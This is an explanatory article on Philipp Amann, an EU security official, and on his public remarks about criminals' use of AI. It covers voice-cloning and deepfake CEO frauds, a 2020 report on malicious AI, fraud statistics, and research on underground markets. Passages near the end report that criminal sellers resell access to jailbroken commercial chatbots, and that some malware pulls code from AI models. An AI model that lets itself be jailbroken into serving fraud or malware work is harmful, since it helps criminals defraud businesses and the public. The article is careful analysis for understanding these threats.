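# Philipp Amann on AI-enabled cybercrime and deepfake fraud

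## Who Philipp Amann is and what he has said in public

Philipp Amann is a cybersecurity official who heads the Digital Security Division of the European Central Bank (ECB). He previously ran information security at Austrian Post and, before that, was Head of Strategy at the European Cybercrime Centre (EC3), the part of the EU police agency Europol that supports member states' cybercrime investigations. Most of his public comments on criminals' use of artificial intelligence (AI) date from his time at Europol. He was Head of Strategy in 2019, when criminals used an imitated voice in a fraud that several officials considered the first cybercrime to clearly draw on AI. A podcast still introduced him by that title in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT.

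Amann's public record is thin, consisting of some press remarks, a contribution to one long report, a few sentences in a written interview, and some podcast episodes. It is of interest because his office gathered what police forces and security companies across the EU were noticing about new kinds of online crime, and was also supposed to look ahead.

### From Europol to the European Central Bank

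Before joining Europol, Amann worked mostly for international organisations. His official European Commission biography, *Philipp Amann*, lists the International Criminal Court, the chemical weapons watchdog OPCW, the European security body OSCE and the organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty to take effect. He has a doctorate in business informatics from the University of Vienna and a master's degree in forensic computing and cybercrime investigation from University College Dublin, according to *Philipp Amann*, his speaker profile for the IDSF digital security conference.

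The biographies don't date these jobs, so the chronology has to come from interviews and publications that mention his title. He was a senior strategic analyst at EC3 in March 2015, when an interviewer met him at a workshop in Dublin for Forensic Focus' *Philipp Amann, Senior Strategic Analyst, Europol*. He was head of strategy by the time of The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019).

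Sources give Amann different job titles for 2021. eucrim's *Policing in Cyberspace* lists him as EC3's Head of Expertise and Stakeholder Management in June, while Swiss Cyber Storm's conference page *Philipp Amann* (2021) lists him as Head of Strategy. Both are probably short forms of one title, since Metaverse Safety Week's *Philipp Amann* gives his former job as Head of Strategy, Expertise, and Stakeholder Management.

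He was apparently still at Europol on 27 July 2023, when the Future of Cyber Risk podcast released *Europol's Philipp Amann on Building Better Methods of Information Sharing* (2023). By early 2025 he was Group Chief Information Security Officer at Austrian Post, according to *Cybercrime-Trends 2025*, a report by SoSafe, which sells security training. The report's English edition, *Cybercrime Trends 2025* (2025), is dated 11 March 2025. He therefore changed jobs between those dates, or a little earlier if the podcast was recorded well before its release. At Austrian Post he led two programmes to make the group comply with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors. His most recent move was to the ECB, but no source gives a date for it.

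Amann's job at the ECB is to protect the bank's own systems, while its supervisory arm instructs commercial banks. This distinction matters when attributing the ECB's many statements about AI. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reported that Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the Single Supervisory Mechanism, told eurozone banks in 2026 to tighten their defences against AI-led attacks, and nothing connects Amann with the wording of that message.

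### EC3 and the job of its strategy head

EC3 opened in January 2013. National police forces bring the cases, and the centre provides analysis and technical help and coordinates cross-border operations. Amann explained this arrangement to Viktor Sonebäck, a writer at the bank Nordea, in *Cybercriminals can attack through your connected fridge or lightbulb*. Since 2014 EC3 has also hosted the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce, in which investigators from EU and non-EU agencies work as one team. Its partners include Interpol and the FBI.

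The head of strategy is less directly involved in this work. RSA Conference's *Philipp Amann* describes a unit that assesses trends and threats, gives investigations strategic support, runs prevention campaigns and builds police forces' skills. The job also included assessing current and future technology, according to IDSF, and this led him to AI.

Amann's unit also managed three advisory groups, one each for internet security companies, the financial sector and communication providers. About 70 senior people from industry sat on them. The groups were useful for following AI-enabled fraud because banks see the payments and security companies see the tools, often before any victim goes to the police. The drawback is that companies selling protection have reason to take new threats seriously early, and perhaps to overrate them.

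The best-known product Amann oversaw is the Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA), Europol's recurring report on cybercrime. EC3 published the first edition, *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (iOCTA)*, in 2014, and its foreword presents it as the centre's flagship strategic report. For the 2021 edition, the project team surveyed every EU member state, a few non-EU countries, members of the advisory groups and Europol's own specialists, according to Tripwire's *Europol IOCTA Report*.

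A survey of this sort records only what police and companies have already recognised. If the victim of a fraud never reports it, or reports it without realising that the voice on the phone was synthetic, the survey will miss the use of AI. Amann knew about this problem, and when Sonebäck asked him which kinds of attacker account for most online crime, he said it was difficult to say because of poor visibility, underreporting and the lack of common definitions. EC3's forward-looking technology assessments avoid this limit by covering what criminals could do, but readers then have to distinguish claims about actual crimes from claims about possible ones, as they do with Amann's own remarks.

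### The terms

Most of these crimes are older than the AI now used to commit them. **Phishing** is posing as a trusted sender in messages to obtain passwords, payments or access. **Business email compromise** is fraud committed through a hijacked or imitated business email account. It often goes together with **CEO fraud**, in which someone poses as a senior executive to get an employee to send money or data. All three depend on the victim believing a false identity, which AI can make more convincing.

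A **deepfake** is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. **Voice cloning** uses AI and recordings of a person to produce speech that sounds like them. Fraudsters can use either to commit CEO fraud.

Deepfake fraud does not always succeed, however. The Swiss cybersecurity office, BACS (2024), described an attempt in which the fraudsters manipulated only the boss's face. The clothes were not his usual style, the voice was a poor imitation, and the target recognized the fraud fairly quickly. BACS also described strangers calling companies to ask for information, and warned that the callers could use recordings of whoever answered to build a deepfake.

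**Crime-as-a-service** is the sale or rental of criminal tools and skills to people who could not build them. Europol said in a podcast about ransomware that customers pay a user fee, a rental fee or a percentage of the takings. This lowers the **barrier to entry**, which is the skill, money and time a person needs to commit a given crime. Amann made the same point to Sonebäck, adding that beginners can now launch attacks far out of proportion to their technical ability.

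**AI-as-a-service** means AI capabilities offered ready to use over the internet, so that the user needs little expertise. Like crime-as-a-service, it may lower the barrier to entry, but the seller is usually an ordinary company with mostly honest customers, so police can hardly try to shut down a commercial speech generator the way they can a market for stolen passwords. A **large language model** is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, trained on text to write and answer in ordinary language and in code. It can help criminals write fluent phishing messages and possibly malware.

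### The statements on AI, and whose words they are

Amann has spoken in public about cybercrime far more often than about AI. When Forensic Focus interviewed him in 2015 and asked how digital forensics would change over the next few years, he named the Internet of Things, big data, the cloud, encryption and virtual currencies, but not AI. *The Cyber Blue Line* (2021), which he wrote for Europol with the cyberpsychologist Mary Aiken, is about the role of policing in cyberspace. He appeared on the 401 Access Denied podcast in 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. The published description of that episode, *Building a Safer Cyberspace with Philipp Amann*, mentions ransomware and supply-chain attacks but not AI, though a few lines about a 49-minute conversation are weak evidence of what he left out.

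His most direct treatment of AI is *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Ciancaglini, Gibson and colleagues. Europol published it with the security company Trend Micro and UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, and UNICRI (2020) announced it on 19 November of that year. His other traceable statements on AI and crime are few.

| Date | Source | Form | Whose words |
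|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Wall Street Journal | Comments in a news report on the voice-cloning fraud | The newspaper's paraphrase |
| 19 November 2020 | Ciancaglini and colleagues | Joint report | Seven authors, Amann among them |
| No exact date, after November 2022 | Sonebäck | Written interview | His own |
| 27 July 2023 | Future of Cyber Risk podcast | Podcast episode | The published summary's |

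The interview with Sonebäck is the best evidence of the four because the answers are in Amann's own words. Its date is uncertain, but he mentions ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, and a caption describes him as the former head of strategy. He spends only a few sentences on AI, in an answer about threats to companies in general, so the interview is good evidence of what he thought worth mentioning to a bank's corporate clients, but it contains little of his reasoning.

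The Wall Street Journal paraphrased Amann without quoting him directly. A paraphrase in a serious newspaper normally gets the gist right, but this one leaves it unclear how sure he was. In the sentence on future attacks, the reporter writes that an increase is hard to predict, then gives what "Mr. Amann said" about hackers' motives. The caveat about prediction may be Amann's or the reporter's. Europol was not involved in the investigation, so Amann was commenting on the case from outside.

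The 2020 report presents a different difficulty. It is long and explicit, but it has seven authors. Three worked for Trend Micro, two for UNICRI, and two, Amann and Aglika Klayn, for EC3. Amann is also listed as one of three people responsible for management. It is fair to hold him to the report's main conclusions, but any of the seven could have written a particular sentence or prediction, so these should be attributed to all of them.

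The summary of Amann's 2023 appearance on the Future of Cyber Risk podcast mentions criminals who are starting to use AI to impersonate CEOs, write better code and produce more convincing spam. This shows that the subject came up, but not how he phrased it or whether he voiced any doubts.

Two quotations from Amann published by security companies are not relevant here, though they appear to be. SoSafe's *Cybercrime-Trends 2025* discusses AI at length and gives it a separate chapter, but it quotes Amann in the chapter on the market for cybercrime. There he says, in German, that it takes an international network to defeat an international network, referring to cooperation between the public and private sectors. His appearance in the report does not show that he supports SoSafe's claims about AI.

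The other is on Palo Alto Networks' author page, *Dr. Philipp Amann*, where he describes data manipulation as a moving target for people who fight crime online. The phrase could cover altered bank records or falsified logs just as well as deepfakes, and the sentence doesn't mention AI, so it is no basis for attributing a view on deepfakes to him.

Europol's own publications are the most likely to be misattributed to Amann. Its 2022 report on deepfakes and 2023 report on ChatGPT covered subjects within his remit and appeared while he was apparently still at EC3, but no source names him as an author of either. Europol credits individuals on some publications, including the 2020 report and his paper with Aiken, so there is no good reason to add his name where it is absent. It is safer to credit the institution, as the Hungarian National Assembly's background note *Cybercrime* (2024) does for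 Europol's work on criminal uses of AI. Amann oversaw the delivery of the IOCTA, which makes him responsible for it as a manager but not necessarily its writer. A newer Europol report on cybercrime, covered in The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy* (April 2026), came out after he had left.

After bringing up deepfakes and large language models, Amann told Sonebäck that "we [Europol] have covered these trends in dedicated reports", and pointed readers to Europol's website. This is some evidence that he agreed with the reports' broad outlines.

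## The 2019 voice-cloning fraud and his first comments on it

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a phone call from a man he believed to be his boss, the head of the firm's German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, concluded that fraudsters had cloned the boss's voice. The Wall Street Journal reported the case that August and included three remarks by Amann, which are his earliest traceable public comments on criminals' use of AI.

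### The calls

Almost everything known about the fraud comes from Euler Hermes, which declined to name either company. Its fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, told The Wall Street Journal that the victim recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The two men had spoken directly several times, according to a Washington Post story that the NZ Herald reprinted. The first call came late on a Friday afternoon. The caller used the victim's name, said the payment would spare the company late-payment fines, and emailed the bank details.

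Once the money had gone, the fraudsters rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the British firm. Later that day they made a third call, again in the boss's voice, and asked for a second payment. The reimbursement hadn't arrived and this call came from an Austrian number, so the victim became suspicious and didn't pay. The first payment couldn't be recovered because the fraudsters had moved it from the Hungarian account to Mexico and then on to other places. Investigators found no suspects, and the police investigation had ended by the time the story came out.

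The Washington Post adds that after the second request for money, the victim phoned his real boss, and the impostor rang while the two were still talking. That would make at least four calls, while The Wall Street Journal reports three, but the accounts are otherwise consistent. In both, the victim recognized the fraud without any technical means of detecting a fake voice.

### Was the voice synthetic?

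Nobody recorded the call, so nobody could analyse it. The evidence that the fraudsters used AI is the victim's impression that the voice was right and an experiment by Kirsch, who copied his own voice with a commercial product and thought the result sounded real. The experiment shows that fraudsters could have cloned the boss's voice in 2019, but not that they did, and Euler Hermes did not know which software they might have used. A good human mimic could also have fooled the victim, especially over a phone line and with an hour to act.

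Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) raised this doubt within weeks. It described several reported frauds with synthetic voices, including this one, and noted that no one had produced concrete evidence that the audio was synthetic. Deeptrace built tools to detect deepfakes, so it had a commercial reason to believe the story, which makes its doubt more persuasive.

Euler Hermes also had an interest, since it sells insurance against fraud. *From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket* (Croft, 2019) reports that it went public to raise awareness. But it paid the claim in full, so it doesn't seem to have saved any money by blaming AI. Voice cloning remains a plausible but unproven explanation of the case.

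Amann assumed that the fraudsters had used AI, at least as the newspaper paraphrased him. Europol was not involved in the investigation, and nothing suggests that he had evidence beyond what the insurer was telling reporters.

### Amann's three remarks

Some officials believed the fraud was the first cybercrime to clearly draw on AI. Amann said this was unclear, because other victims might not have reported such attacks, or the authorities might not have noticed that AI was used.

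Both gaps also affect Europol's surveys of cybercrime. A company that has paid an impostor may prefer to keep quiet, and even the company in this case remained anonymous.

Amann already had some reason for caution, because the security company Symantec said it had found at least three cases of fraudsters imitating executives' voices, one with losses in the millions of dollars. It wouldn't say whether the energy firm was among them. Deeptrace's objection also applies to reports like these. Victims and insurers can wrongly conclude that AI was used, an error Amann is not reported to have mentioned, so early counts may be too high as well as too low.

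He also said that it was hard to predict whether attacks using AI would soon increase, but that criminals were more likely to adopt the technology if it made attacks more successful or more profitable. This condition matters because CEO fraud also works without AI, so a fraudster has to compare the two methods and won't use AI just because it exists.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forged email in a thousand brings in €100,000, and that a fraudster can send a thousand of them in the day it takes to prepare one cloned call. The emails then bring in an average of €100,000 a day. To match that, the fraudster would have to succeed with every call or seek a much larger sum. Cloning becomes worthwhile for ordinary targets only when it takes much less work or when employees stop trusting emails.

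Voice cloning was already becoming easier in 2019. A company called Lyrebird let anyone copy a voice from as little as a minute of recorded speech, although Croft noted that high-quality deepfakes still took skill and experience. In m-q.ch's *Allianz Trade claims statistics* (2024), Tom Alby, an executive at Allianz Trade (formerly Euler Hermes), described voice cloning as practically available off the shelf.

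The €220,000 taken in 2019 was not an unusual amount for a fake-boss fraud. Most such frauds in Allianz Trade's 2023 claims cost between the low and middle six figures. If the fraudsters did clone the voice, it may have improved their chances of success.

Amann's third remark was about bots, programs that could have answered the victim's questions automatically. It was unclear whether the attackers had used any, but he said that if they had, the case might have been even harder to investigate. The newspaper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a program gives investigators less to work with than a person, who has to be somewhere at a particular time, has habits of speech, and can hold only one conversation at once. This was the most speculative of the three remarks, because nothing indicated that there had been a bot. A person could have typed replies for the software to speak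 or talked through a program that changed their voice.

### The Arup video call

Irakli Beridze, who headed the AI and robotics centre at UNICRI, made the most accurate forecast in The Wall Street Journal's article when he said fake video could be even more useful to criminals than fake audio. He said a victim who saw the boss's familiar facial expressions on a video call would have no doubts.

Something very similar happened in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. A finance employee received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, according to the South China Morning Post. He was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reported, but put his doubts aside after a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He then made 15 transfers to five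 bank accounts over a week, totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), roughly a hundred times the loss in the 2019 case.

Everyone else on the call was fake. Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent in the Hong Kong police, said the fraudsters had found public video and audio, on YouTube and elsewhere, of the people they were impersonating, and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. The videos were pre-recorded and involved no interaction with the victim, Chan said in Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The evidence for this case is better than for the energy firm's, because the police described the method and Arup confirmed the use of fake voices and images, as quoted in Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*.

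The case fits Amann's remark about success and profit well. The fraud began as ordinary phishing, but the message alone left the employee suspicious. The fraudsters used deepfakes to fake a whole meeting and overcome that suspicion, and the $25.6 million they gained made the effort worthwhile for them.

This case gives less support to his remark about bots. The fraudsters avoided the difficulty of a live conversation by staging a meeting in which the employee only had to listen to instructions. The police had made no arrests when they announced the case, so a fraud could be hard to solve even without automated replies.

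Interpol's 2026 assessment of financial fraud later reported that criminals in the Asia-Pacific region had used deepfake audio of executives during real-time phone calls to authorise transfers, according to ThePrint. Amann had in mind software that also chose the words, and the reported calls don't establish that this happened.

### How common deepfake fraud has become

Police agencies now treat the method as established but rarely count cases of it. Europol's *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), its assessment of serious and organised crime in the EU, states that deepfakes are "now being used in CEO fraud" and that AI makes it easier to enter the criminal market. Europol expects business email compromise to increase further, but the report gives no number of deepfake cases and still calls the technology an emerging type of impersonation. According to ASIS International, Europol's 2026 cybercrime assessment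 also lists CEO fraud among the crimes in which criminals use AI.

The best figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints victims made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and marks those that mention AI.

| 2025 complaints to the FBI | All complaints | AI-related | All losses | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
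| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.05 billion | $30 million (1.0%) |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.65 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |

These figures cover more than deepfakes. The FBI's category also includes emails, scripts and fake profiles written with chatbots, so reported fraud with cloned voices or faked video must be a smaller part of it. The bureau put losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller clones the voice of a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. The figures can't show a trend, because this was the first year the FBI reported AI-related complaints separately, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* (2026).

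The undercounting that Amann described in 2019 affects these numbers too. The FBI takes the gap between AI-related and total investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the gap could equally consist of frauds that used no AI, and nobody can separate the two using the complaints alone.

Even if the true number of AI-related cases of business email compromise were ten times the reported number, about 95% of complaints would still not involve AI.

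In the FBI's totals, AI-related cases of business email compromise cost victims about $224,000 each on average, against $123,000 for all such cases. We would expect this if criminals used AI where it was profitable, but with only 135 AI-related complaints, one or two large losses could shift the average. Better-organised gangs may also both use AI and pick richer targets, which would raise the average even if AI itself did not increase losses.

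Interpol's much more dramatic estimate is that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, according to Gulf News' *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442 billion in 2025*. The article also says Interpol expects fraud to grow significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is more available and barriers to entry are low. If the estimate is anywhere near right, the condition Amann set for wider adoption has been met. But it covers every use of AI in fraud, and programs that write thousands of messages may account for more of the profit than cloned voices do. Interpol also found that classic scams, including business email compromise, were still the most common, according to a summary by the security company Bitdefender.

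The effect of deepfakes is hard to find in overall insurance totals. Allianz Trade's cases of fraud by fake bosses rose by 31% in 2023, while the losses from them fell by 55%. The insurer expected those losses to more than double in 2024 and took this as an indication that fraudsters were using AI tools, but it did not say how many cases involved a cloned voice or a faked video. The company's figures for Germany also show that employees stealing from their own firms, who have no need to impersonate anyone, accounted for 55% of all reported cases in 2023 and about three quarters of the reported losses.

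Ordinary CEO fraud is thriving without fake voices. *Increased fraud attempts through BEC* (August 2026), a warning from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, reported that more and more criminals were targeting Austrian organisations in this way. CERT.at stressed that the fraud took little technical effort and in most cases relied mainly on a credible story and a rough idea of how companies approve payments. The warning doesn't mention deepfakes. The fraudsters often claim that the person they are impersonating can't be reached by phone, which keeps the exchange in writing, so they don't need to fake a voice. CERT.at advises ringing that person on a number already on file.

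## The 2020 report he co-wrote on criminal uses of AI

Amann's comments in 2019 concerned one disputed fraud. A year later he co-wrote and helped manage *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on criminals' use of AI in general. Ciancaglini and colleagues asked whether anyone had seen criminals abusing AI, and found some examples, most of them minor. They predicted many more because they expected AI to lower the barrier to entry. Later research supports only part of that prediction.

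### How the report was made

Europol, UNICRI and Trend Micro combined their own research with the results of a workshop they held in March 2020. Its participants came from the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce, the International Criminal Court and the advisory groups that Amann's unit managed, so some of the evidence probably came from people he already worked with.

The title distinguishes between *uses* of AI, where it helps criminals attack something else, for example by writing scam emails, and *abuses*, where criminals attack or trick an AI system itself. In one experiment the report cites, a small piece of tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign made an image-recognition system read it as 85 mph more than half the time. The report is inconsistent with these terms and often refers to the "abuse" of deepfakes, which are a use by its own definition.

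The report's chapter on the present covers anything documented, including researchers' demonstrations as well as crimes, while the chapter on the future covers possibilities for which Amann and his co-authors had no evidence yet.

### Why AI might create more criminals

The central argument starts with crime-as-a-service, which already lets unskilled people rent most of what they need for an attack. AI used to be harder to obtain this way because someone had to collect data, train a model and keep it running. Once companies offer AI-as-a-service, users no longer need those skills. More people can then carry out attacks, and each can reach more victims because software does work that people used to do. Amann made a version of this argument again after ChatGPT appeared.

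Training a model takes a large initial investment in data and expertise, which a criminal supplier could recover by selling to many customers. Ciancaglini and colleagues therefore expected crime-as-a-service to include more and more AI.

Their best illustration of scale is the ordinary email scam, where the scammer's main burden is the time it takes to persuade people. If 1,000 people answer and each person's first three replies take the scammer two minutes apiece to write, the scammer has 100 hours of work before knowing who is likely to pay. Software that handled those exchanges would let the scammer concentrate on the most promising victims.

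The report came out five months after OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model that preceded ChatGPT. Amann and his co-authors noticed that GPT-3 could turn a plain description into working code, and thought this could produce a new generation of "script kiddies", people with little technical knowledge who attack with ready-made tools. They also expected convincing phishing emails in less widely spoken languages.

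They don't discuss a weakness in the argument. If unskilled criminals can already rent what they need, a lack of technical skill isn't holding them back, so AI has less of a barrier to remove.

### What it documented and what it forecast

Amann and his co-authors judged that the use of AI to improve malware was still in its infancy. Nearly all their examples were demonstrations by security researchers. They nonetheless called these techniques "proof that criminals are already taking steps to broaden the use of AI", which doesn't follow, because a researcher's demonstration shows only that a technique is possible.

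To look for real cases, they wrote detection rules for three popular kinds of machine-learning software and ran them on VirusTotal, an online service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs. They considered only files that at least two of those programs had flagged as malicious. After they removed some false positives, no files remained. They then searched Trend Micro's own records for malware that connected to AI services run by cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and found none.

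They acknowledged that this can't prove no such malware existed. The VirusTotal rules matched recognisable pieces of text, so they would have missed anything a criminal had disguised or written from scratch. Still, two different searches found none, which is decent evidence that AI malware was rare.

Amann and his co-authors found more examples on underground forums, though they wrote that the number of discussions was "not significant yet". Users advertised bots that imitated human listeners to inflate the play counts of songs on Spotify, and asked about AI that could cheat in online games. Others shared tools for guessing passwords, finding a person's social media accounts from a photo, and cloning a voice from five seconds of speech. Many of these tools were free and open source.

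The clearest case of AI sold as a criminal service was a program that solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. It rented for 4,000 rubles (about $54) a week, but it was far from a tool that would let a beginner rob a bank.

| Subject | Documented in 2020 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Researchers' demonstrations | Ransomware that chooses its targets and evades defences |
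| Scams | Forum posts about tools for researching victims | Automated conversations with victims |
| Programming | GPT-3's ability to write code | Attacks by people who can't program |
| Deepfakes | Mostly pornography, with a few frauds | Extortion and manipulation of share prices |
| Criminal services | CAPTCHA solving and made-to-order deepfakes | A much wider range of AI services |

The report ends with a case study of deepfakes. Amann and his co-authors treat the 2019 voice fraud as a definite deepfake and don't mention the doubts about it, but they are otherwise fairly restrained. They found "surprisingly few" reports of malicious use outside pornography, which made up 96% of the 15,000 deepfake videos that Deeptrace found online in 2019.

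They gave three reasons: people usually exposed fake content quickly, convincing videos took considerable skill, and older methods of fraud were cheaper and probably worked better. The last reason resembles Amann's 2019 remark about success and profit. Europol had its own example of a cheaper method. Criminals edited audio from a public interview with its former executive director, apparently without AI, and used it to get €10,000 from a victim, who later phoned Europol to ask for the money back.

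The authors expected these obstacles to shrink as the tools improved. A year later, three of them added the case of a $35 million bank theft involving voice cloning in a set of slides, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sancho, Eira and Klayn, 2021).

The report's recommendations are broad, and few are specific enough for anyone to check whether they worked. It recommends that police use AI against crime, under ethical guidelines and effective oversight. Developers should build security and privacy into AI systems from the start, and governments should write rules that don't depend on a particular technology. The report also recommends more forward-looking threat assessments, better public awareness, closer cooperation with industry, and less politically loaded rhetoric about AI in cybersecurity. The most practical advice, from the case study, is to hang up on a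 suspicious call and ring the person back.

### Trend Micro's interest in the threat

Trend Micro, which sells protection against cybercrime, employed three of the seven authors and supplied one of the databases. The company's own web series appears in one recommendation as an example of how to raise awareness. A reader could object that Trend Micro had a commercial reason to make criminal AI look more advanced than it was.

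The report contains fairly good evidence that the company wasn't trying to exaggerate. It includes two searches that found nothing, one of them in the company's own records, and lists reasons why criminals weren't bothering with deepfakes. The authors also labelled their future scenarios as speculative.

The objection is stronger against their interpretation. After finding no AI malware, they still concluded that malware developers might plausibly be using AI undetected. That may have been true, but no search result could have counted against it. Europol and UNICRI's involvement doesn't fully remove the problem, because organisations that fight crime also benefit when governments take new threats seriously.

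The publicity was less careful than the report. In UNICRI's press release, Martin Roesler of Trend Micro said that cybercriminals "have always been early adopters of the latest technology", although the case study had tried to explain why they were slow to adopt deepfakes. The release doesn't mention the empty searches, and neither does Riehle's (2021) *Report on Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a short notice for lawyers that concentrates on the recommendations. Anyone who read only these would have learned about the forecast but missed most of the evidence for caution.

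### What criminals can buy now

As the report predicted, a market in criminal AI services appeared. WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, launched in March 2023, and many imitators followed. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, two of the 2020 report's authors, Ciancaglini and Sancho, examined this market as it stood at the end of 2025. They found no models that criminals had built themselves and were running on their own infrastructure. Most sellers instead offered access to commercial chatbots they had jailbroken, meaning they had found ways around the safety rules.

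One service, Xanthorox, charged $300 a month for what it described as an uncensored model running on its own machines. Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded that it was probably passing requests to mainstream models from companies such as Google. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reported that another tool, advertised in February 2025, appeared to be a wrapper around xAI's chatbot Grok.

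It is hard to say how many of the products work. The available counts mostly measure services and advertising:

- Lin and colleagues examined 212 criminal chatbot services in 2023 and found that they relied on just eight underlying systems, according to Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*
- *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) covers three forums and identifies 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, while in the other twelve, skilled users explained how to build one.
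- Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied more than 160 forum conversations. WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkGPT accounted for 60% of the product mentions, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*.

None of these figures gives the proportion of scams. Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes many of the platforms as either elaborate scams or resold jailbreaks, often with low success rates and false promises of privacy. Help Net Security also reports short-lived services and disputes over quality. Brand names are unreliable because unrelated sellers have repeatedly reused the WormGPT name. Hughes and colleagues found that the developers of one well-known criminal chatbot eventually admitted on a forum that it was just an unrestricted chatbot, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work as well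 or better.

Uncensored open models are a partial exception to the resale pattern because people can run them without a commercial provider, but Ciancaglini and Sancho considered those available at the end of 2025 weaker than a jailbroken commercial model.

The 2020 report was right about the market, but Amann and his co-authors wrongly expected criminal suppliers to make the initial investment and recover it from customers. Instead, ordinary AI companies made the investment, and criminals resell the result. According to the security company ReliaQuest, this is because effective attack tools are expensive and difficult to build, and remain unreliable. Jailbreaking also blurs the report's main distinction, because the seller abuses an AI system so that the customer can use it for crime.

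### Whether newcomers or experts benefit

Many security companies believe that the barrier to entry has fallen. Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote that it "has collapsed". Palo Alto Networks' research team thinks that criminal chatbots lower the barrier, according to Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts*. Janus (2026) goes furthest, arguing in *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a UNICRI article, that sophisticated campaigns are becoming accessible to almost anyone, with "no skills required, just foul intentions". Janus works for a company that secures AI systems.

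One of her examples is PromptLock, ransomware that gets an AI model to write its harmful code. Ciancaglini and Sancho explain that it was a demonstration by researchers at New York University, but they leave open whether criminals had also drawn on it. They list five malware programs that get code from AI models, including one that Ukraine's computer emergency team tentatively linked to Russian state hackers. Such programs apparently didn't exist in 2020. Although Ciancaglini and Sancho think the barrier has collapsed, they doubted that the technique would become common, because an AI company can cut off the malware's access and the generated code doesn't always work.

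The best independent test comes from Hughes and colleagues, who collected 97,895 discussion threads about AI from cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely. They found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used criminal chatbots to learn or to build working tools. Forum users with some programming skill saved time with ordinary AI assistants, mainly on generic coding, because they knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes.

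Their explanation identifies the weakness in the 2020 argument. Beginners could already get ready-made scripts, so having to write code rarely stopped them. They still had to find victims, avoid detection and collect the money.

Hughes and colleagues then extended the data to July 2026. From January that year, forum users adopted AI coding assistants on a large scale, especially Anthropic's Claude, but beginners kept complaining that they couldn't get useful results. Others finished a program with AI but couldn't make money from it. Users also hardly discussed attacking the AI systems that companies had introduced, so the "abuse" half of the report's forecast is barely visible on these forums, apart from jailbreaking.

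Their evidence is limited because the forums are open to anyone, so they reveal little about closed groups, and because successful criminals may keep their methods to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the tools were transforming crime, someone would be selling guides and add-ons on the forums, as happened with earlier innovations. This is reasonable, but a change confined to professional gangs would not show up there.

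Research on a different forum suggests something similar. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, analysed about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark web forum. They found that generative AI had spread widely in communities where people exchange knowledge, but hardly at all in those devoted to practical steps such as forging documents and laundering money. People in the first group may be learning from AI, but their posts about it don't prove that it helps them.

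Some security companies have reached similar conclusions. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes AI mainly as a way for existing operations to speed up routine tasks, such as drafting phishing messages. The most ambitious attack that Ciancaglini and Sancho discuss was an espionage campaign carried out with the help of Claude, apparently by a skilled, well-funded, state-backed group.

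The 2020 forecast seems to have held up better for deception than for hacking. The 2020 report had listed technical skill as one of the main obstacles, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found free deepfake services. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, one seller of fake intimate content described answering customers in a cloned voice and occasionally joining video calls with a deepfaked face. He had first spent money on a computer and software, and had been building up his online personas for months. Forum members mostly speculated about deepfake fraud against companies, which the researchers suspected was confined to more professional groups.

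## What he said before and after ChatGPT

Amann co-wrote a report on criminal uses of AI two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. His known remarks on AI since the release are brief. In the most detailed one, he mentioned AI only after ransomware, CEO fraud and several other threats.

### From ransomware to AI

Joseph Carson interviewed Amann for the 401 Access Denied podcast in September 2022. The published description of the interview puts ransomware and supply-chain attacks first and doesn't mention AI. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's data to extort money, and in a supply-chain attack criminals break into a supplier to reach its customers.

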